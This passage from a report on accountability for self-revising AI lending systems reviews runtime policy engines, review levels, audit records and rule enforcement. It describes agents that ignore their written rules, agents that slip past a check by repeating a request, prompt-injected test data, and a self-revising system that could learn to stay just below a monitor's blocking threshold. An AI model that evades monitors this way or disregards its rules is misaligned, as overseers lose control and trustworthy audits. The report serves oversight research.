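| Consultant | Recommends, and a person decides | Effectively, if people really challenge the recommendation |
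| Approver | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while a person monitors | Accountability is clear, but harder to exercise, and firms may struggle to show meaningful human control |

The table applies to the lender's rule changes as well as its loan decisions. A manager who signs off each new rule is an approver, and one who lets the system adopt rules by itself is an observer. But a lender can be in one row for its loans and another for its rule changes. Under version 12, people decided cases like Ms A's, even if the software was free to change that arrangement. A supervisor who asked only how the lender decides loans would have put it in too safe a row.

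None of the firms that contributed to the review wanted to change the regime's basic model, but many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Mills recommends that the FCA provide it and monitor how quickly firms move towards the last two rows. Firms have an interest in asking for guidance because following it makes a manager safer, but a manager can hardly prepare a defence without knowing what the regulator will expect.

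The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. According to Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The lawyer David Rundle complains in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what regulators expect. A senior manager at a UK lender therefore knows that accountability is a concern, but still has to guess which tests and records would be enough for a system that writes its own rules.

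### Who answers for version 13

Suppose the invented lender bought its system from a vendor. The software proposes rules and tests them. An analyst checks the test results, and the head of lending has authority over the rules. The analyst reviews rule changes, not individual applications.

In the first scenario, the head of lending approved version 13 on 9 March, the day before it took effect. The test report showed fewer defaults and a small fall in overall approvals, with no figures for separate groups. The analyst recommended the rule.

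In the second case, nobody approved version 13. In January, the head of lending had allowed the system to adopt any rule that cut defaults by at least half a percentage point and lowered overall approvals by no more than 5 points. Version 13 met both conditions. The analyst audits a monthly sample of the adopted rules, and version 13 was not in the March sample.

| | Manager approved version 13 | System adopted version 13 alone |
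|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Answers for known weaknesses of the test that it did not disclose | The same, and for automatic adoption if it was the default or the vendor recommended it |
| Lender | Answers to applicants for every refusal | The same |
| Head of lending | Answers for approving the rule without asking about groups | Answers for letting software replace human review with refusal |
| Analyst | Answers for the quality of the check | Answers for the audits, but not for a rule outside the sample |

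The lender is in the same position in both columns because it refused the loans and chose how to make the decisions. If all 65 wrongly refused seasonal workers had borrowed elsewhere and each paid €300 more in interest, full compensation would cost €19,500. The lender should pay this before trying to recover some of it from the vendor under their contract, so that applicants don't have to wait while the two companies argue about a test report.

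In some ways, the head of lending made a worse mistake in the second scenario, despite never having seen version 13. The January decision allowed any number of rules like version 13, whereas approving version 13 itself allowed only one. The January decision was also easier to get right, because the manager only had to decide whether software should be able to take people out of the process, without predicting anything about falling incomes or seasonal work.

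The analyst in the first scenario deserves serious blame only for something like seeing that approvals for seasonal workers had fallen and leaving this out of the recommendation. Although the analyst was the last person to study the figures, the lender chose the report format and the workload, and in some experiments people who check machine proposals miss most planted errors.

Small changes to the facts would change who is responsible. If the report had shown the fall to 48% and the manager had approved the rule anyway, the analyst would have done the job properly and the manager would have knowingly accepted the harm. If a fault in the vendor's software had made the report show 61%, the manager would have a good defence and the lender would have a strong claim against the vendor.

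The lender could have settled much of this beforehand by writing down who does what. It could have borrowed from the voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks providers of the most powerful models to allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the lender, the board could oversee the risk, the head of lending could own it, the analyst could monitor it, and internal auditors could check the other three. The lender would also have to update the list when people leave. A manager who switched on automatic adoption in January might leave by March, and the successor might not know about the setting.

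Responsibility can also grow while a rule is in force. The AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it may present certain risks, a duty that Reed and colleagues regard as absolute. Suppose the analyst told the head of lending on 20 March that version 13 was refusing an unusual number of seasonal workers, and the head of lending waited until 2 April to withdraw it. The rule was in force for 23 days, so if the 65 wrongful refusals were spread evenly, more than half of them came in the last 13 days. For those refusals, the head of lending had both the knowledge and the control that Matthias requires, in either scenario.

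## Which system designs meet which requirements

A manager who is accountable for a rule like version 13 needs software that can limit, test, record and withdraw such rules. For each requirement, the table lists a component that could meet it, the evidence that component produces, and what people still have to provide.

| Requirement | Component | Evidence it produces | What no component can supply |
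|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on change | A change plan, enforced by code the system cannot edit | Permitted changes and blocked attempts | A decision on how much change is acceptable |
| Testing | An admission test with protected cases | Results for each case and group | Groups that nobody thought to count |
| Supervision | An approval step and a way to suspend rules | Who approved what, and what they saw | A reviewer who pays attention |
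| Records | A decision log and stored rule-set versions | Inputs, version, output and human action | Facts that never reached the system |
| Explanation | Replay under the recorded version | The facts and rule behind a result | A good reason for having the rule |
| Legal updates | A dated register of legal rules | Which law applied to which case | A settled reading of an unclear law |
| Monitoring | Comparison of results by group and version | Approval rates and alarms | What refused applicants would have done with a loan |
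| Reversal | A working earlier version and a list of affected cases | When the old rule returned, and whom the bad one affected | The time and opportunities people lost |
| A named responsible party | A register linking each rule and setting to a person | A name and a date | The authority and knowledge to answer for the rule |

Some systems described earlier each meet one or two of the requirements in the table. The Self-Healing Harness tests rules before keeping them, Agent Gym requires a person's approval, Five Primitives preserves old definitions, and MasuGate rechecks pending actions. Three designs from March and April 2026 are intended to meet more of the requirements.

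### Judging an agent's whole path

Reading a customer's file is normal for a lender's agent, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore propose checking each action against everything the agent has done before it. They define a policy as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

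Here A is the agent's registered identity, Pᵢ is its path (the i steps it has completed), and s\* is its proposed next action. Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy j. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the check later.

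A program called the policy engine combines the results of all the policies into one score:

vᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it (for example, to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task. An ordinary access permission is a simple policy that depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy, because it can make a violation less likely but cannot prevent one.

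Suppose an agent at the invented lender reads Ms A's payslips and then tries to send her a refusal. One of the paper's eight example policies returns 1 if a high-risk agent is about to act outside the organisation and its path contains no human approval. The engine would hold the letter until someone approved it, even though the refusal is automatic under version 13.

Another example policy scores every external message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If payslips rate 3 out of 5, the policy gives the letter a score of 0.6, even after a person approves it and even though it only tells Ms A about her own income. The lender could raise the blocking threshold above 0.6, but then this policy would no longer stop an agent from sending her payslips to a stranger.

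The combined score is a true probability only if the policies' risks are independent. Thirty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.79, even if several of them measure nearly the same risk. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies can block actions that no single policy would block, and that the tools to manage this do not exist yet.

The framework covers rule changes. When someone edits a policy, Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running the new version in a flag-only mode, like the report-only policies of Microsoft's sign-in agent. The log also records which policy version applied at each step. To detect changes to the agent itself, at the start of each task the engine compares a fingerprint of the agent's current definition with the registered fingerprint and rejects the task if they differ.

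If the lender's rules were part of that definition, version 13 could not have taken effect until the lender registered the agent again. But registration only covers things like whether the agent has a documented purpose, risk class and owner, not how a new rule affects applicants. If the system kept its rules in a separate memory, the fingerprint might not change.

The paper reports no experiments or cases. Its example of a working system is a product from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet checked them against actual violation rates.

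The design also assumes that agents cannot act outside the monitored environment and do not plan ways around the policies. Kaptein and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for now, partly because current agents do not keep a model of themselves between tasks. It is less reasonable for a system that revises its own rules, because that system keeps what it learns. If it can observe which actions the engine blocks, it may learn rules that stay just below the threshold.

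### Fixed steps and four levels of review

Cognitive Core, Seck's step-by-step system described earlier, has nine types of step: retrieving evidence, classifying a case, checking it against rules, investigating, deliberating, writing up the result, challenging the result, reflecting on the system's own reasoning, and setting the level of human review. A language model can choose the order, but ordinary code forces some transitions. For example, the code always sends a written result to the challenge step, and always sends a result that survives to the step that sets the level of review.

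Each decision has one of four levels: it takes effect automatically, takes effect with a 10% chance of a later check, waits for a reviewer's approval, or goes on hold. The system can move a decision above its default level but not below it.

One of Seck's test cases is an appeal against an insurer that refused to pay for surgery at two points in a patient's neck. The patient met the criteria at only one point, so the right answer was to approve surgery there and not at the other. The system first reached that answer, but its challenge step rejected it, its reflection step called for a revision, and the system switched to approving surgery at both points. The new answer also failed its challenge, and the system sent the case to a person.

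Seck included the reflection step to stop the system from abandoning a sound conclusion under pressure, but in this case the system abandoned one anyway. The log still preserves the earlier, correct answer for the reviewer.

Cognitive Core keeps its rules for each field of decisions in text files, which an expert in the field can edit without changing the software. If the insurer changed its criteria for neck surgery, an employee would edit the file. Before the edited version goes live, the system can run it in the background without acting on its output. But the four levels of review apply to decisions about cases, not to edits of these files, so an employee could add version 13 to a lender's file, and the system would apply it and log every refusal correctly. Cognitive Core mainly governs single decisions, and it does not write its own rules.

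The evaluation covered the 11 appeals mentioned earlier. Seck reports scores of 10 for Cognitive Core and six and five for the two simpler agents. The paper's own case-by-case results add up to nine, five and four, so each reported score is too high by one.

Seck puts more weight on the finding that none of Cognitive Core's wrong decisions would have taken effect without review. Both of its errors went to a person, but so did five of its correct decisions. A random selection of seven of the 11 cases would include both errors 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system can detect its own errors. The simpler agents also had little chance to send cases for review, because their prompts, as Seck describes them, offered four possible outcomes and no way to request a review.

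Seck expects a reviewer to look closely at cases that failed a challenge, but reports no results from human reviewers. The design also depends on nine types of step being enough. They were enough for the seven fields Seck set up, but may not be enough for others. Because of the extra steps, Cognitive Core took five to eight minutes for each of four appeals, while the simpler agents took 12 to 83 seconds.

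### What a team of agents leaves on record

Solozobov's Governed Auditable Decisioning is a framework for evidence and does not make or block decisions. It requires six groups of evidence about each decision: the data available, the logic, the boundary between outcomes, signs of quality such as a confidence score, any human override, and the timing and order of events. Teams of AI agents produce none of the six without extra tools.

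Suppose such a team handles Ms A's application. A coordinating agent assigns one agent to read her payslips, another to query a credit agency and a third to recommend an outcome, and then issues the refusal. Each agent keeps its own log in its own format and may discard its working notes when it finishes. If one agent misreads a payslip, the coordinating agent may be unable to detect the mistake, and the agent that made it may not have been given the purpose of the figure.

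Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits on it, the rules it checked and the work it passed on, with an identifier that links these records. These records would make four of the six groups partly available, but they would not show the model's actual logic or the exact boundary between approval and refusal. The design also works only if every agent cooperates, and an outside supplier may refuse to release such records.

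Mistakes caused by bad data may also go undetected. In one of Solozobov's examples, a payment should score 0.85 for fraud risk, but outdated data lower its score to 0.62. That is below the threshold for review, so its record looks exactly like that of a harmless payment. A wrongful refusal can likewise go unnoticed if nobody appeals it.

In these records, a rule change appears only as a new version number or threshold. The framework does not test or approve changes, and its analysis of learned models excludes those that keep learning while in use. It could help the lender show that version 13 was in force when it refused Ms A, but not whether anyone should have allowed it.

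Solozobov evaluated the framework by reasoning alone, with no cases, and gave 24 ratings, one for each group of evidence in each of four kinds of system. Agents score zero under a strict count. If partly available evidence earns half a point, they score 0.17 out of 1 but still come last. Both scores apply only to teams whose agents delegate work freely. Cognitive Core's fixed steps leave more to inspect, so an operator can probably recover much of the missing evidence by restricting how agents divide up a task.

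### Rules outside the model and rules in its weights

These three designs keep their checks outside the language model. An operator can also train the model to follow the rules, which puts the rules in its weights.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks an agent's actions against rules written in a logic language. A lender could write a rule that blocks any refusal based on falling income unless a reviewer has approved it. Code applies the rule before the agent acts, so enforcement does not depend on whether the language model was given the rule or interprets it correctly.

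FORGE's guarantee holds only if the software intercepts every action, the facts it receives are accurate, and the policy expresses what the operator wants. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that let the system modify the policy. A lender could therefore use FORGE to set fixed limits on a system that revises its other rules.

Such checks can be fast. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the company SuperAgentX report a typical check time of about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 policy statements and 17 milliseconds with 5,000. Each result identifies the statement that produced it. The researchers verified the decisions on only nine small test cases and did not cover policies that adapt to changing conditions, which they left for future work.

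*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used an outside check to train the same model that the check supervised. A small model carried out office, banking and travel tasks using data that contained hidden instructions meant to mislead it. The check marked each forbidden action, and training taught the model to prefer runs without any. Measured with the check switched off, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% before training to 10.3% after. With the check on, the share of runs in which it intervened fell from 39.2% to 8.8%.

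Training therefore reduced the number of interruptions, but the model still broke a rule in one run out of ten, so an operator could not remove the check. The model's average success on tasks that required it to change something barely moved, but on travel tasks of that kind it fell from 64.3% to zero in the one training run for which Yu gives separate figures. The model may have learned to avoid such actions altogether. A rule outside the model can also be too strict, but an employee can find and edit it.

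*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used the same written procedures as an outside check and for training. The check blocked a wrong step and warned the agent, although the agent could get through by repeating the same request. Blocking and warning improved compliance for five of seven models, and the weakest models gained the most. Ending a run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four of the seven, because the agent had no chance to recover.

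When Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model on such procedures, its compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and its accuracy by 38 points on patterns it had not seen in training. The two experiments used different models and different artificial tasks, so the figures do not show which method is better. But they fit the explanation that a check can stop a wrong step, while training can also teach the model the right one.

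| | Rule applied by code outside the model | Rule learned in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Stops every violation it can detect, and sometimes actions the user wants | Fewer interruptions, but some violations remain |
| Inspection | An auditor can read the rule and replay it | An auditor can only run test cases |
| Changing one rule | Edit the rule and test the set again | Retrain the model and test everything again |
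| Reversal | Restore one rule or the whole set | Restore an earlier model, including everything it did differently |

Yu's method makes reversal somewhat easier because it stores what the model learned in an adapter, a small separate set of weights. An operator can undo a bad lesson by removing the adapter, but this also removes everything else stored in it. At eBay, by contrast, switching off the written rules restored the fraud detector's original scores exactly.

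It makes sense for a lender to train the model so that it rarely proposes a forbidden action, and also to have code enforce the rules that the law requires or that protect applicants from serious harm. The lender still has to train the model to follow any rule about what it may consider, such as the postcode ban discussed earlier.

### When a model ignores its written rules

Many agents that revise themselves store lessons as written rules that no code enforces. An auditor may not be able to understand such an agent by reading its rules. The coding tools described earlier often broke rules that were in force, and some agents may hardly use their written rules at all.

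Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, using four self-revising systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks. They corrupted the agents' written lessons or replaced them with irrelevant text, then checked whether performance changed. For example, they replaced advice on checking names in search results with lines such as "Literature contains various genres and styles."

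In most tests, performance barely changed when the researchers altered or emptied the lessons. On questions that required several searches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with the real lessons and between 47 and 56 with the altered or emptied ones. Performance usually fell much further when the researchers altered the full records of past attempts that the agents also received. Larger models did better overall but relied no more on the lessons than smaller models did.

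One system stored only lessons, not full records. Removing the lessons section made the system less successful, but replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols had little effect. The model seemed to benefit from having some text there, regardless of its content.

If the lender's system stored the rule "refer applicants with falling incomes to a reviewer" but the model did not apply it, an auditor who read the rules would report a safeguard that did not exist. Rollback could also fail, because deleting a harmful rule would not stop the refusals if the model was refusing applicants for some other reason.

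The lessons in these experiments were mostly general advice, and a model may follow a precise rule such as version 13 more reliably, as agents mostly did in the supermarket study described earlier. The models could also do some of the tasks from general knowledge, so they had little need of the lessons for those. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not show that models ignore written rules in general, but an operator that relies on such rules has to show that its model follows them.

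An auditor can measure how much a rule affects decisions by changing the rule and keeping the cases the same. Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 applicants with falling incomes when its instructions include the rule, and 84 when unrelated text of the same length replaces it. The rule accounts for only about six of the refusals, so the lender would be wrong to give it as the main reason for most of them. The test for admitting new rules needs the same comparison, since a rule might otherwise pass only because the model does better with extra text.

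If code applies the rules, the model cannot ignore them, but the code may not match the policy that people read. Software generated Yu's checks from one-page policies in ordinary English, and three of the checks departed from the sentences they were meant to enforce. Yu also found 71 successful runs that contained an action the check would have blocked, and in 26 of them the user had asked for that action. An auditor who read only the English policy would have missed this, so auditors must also test the code.
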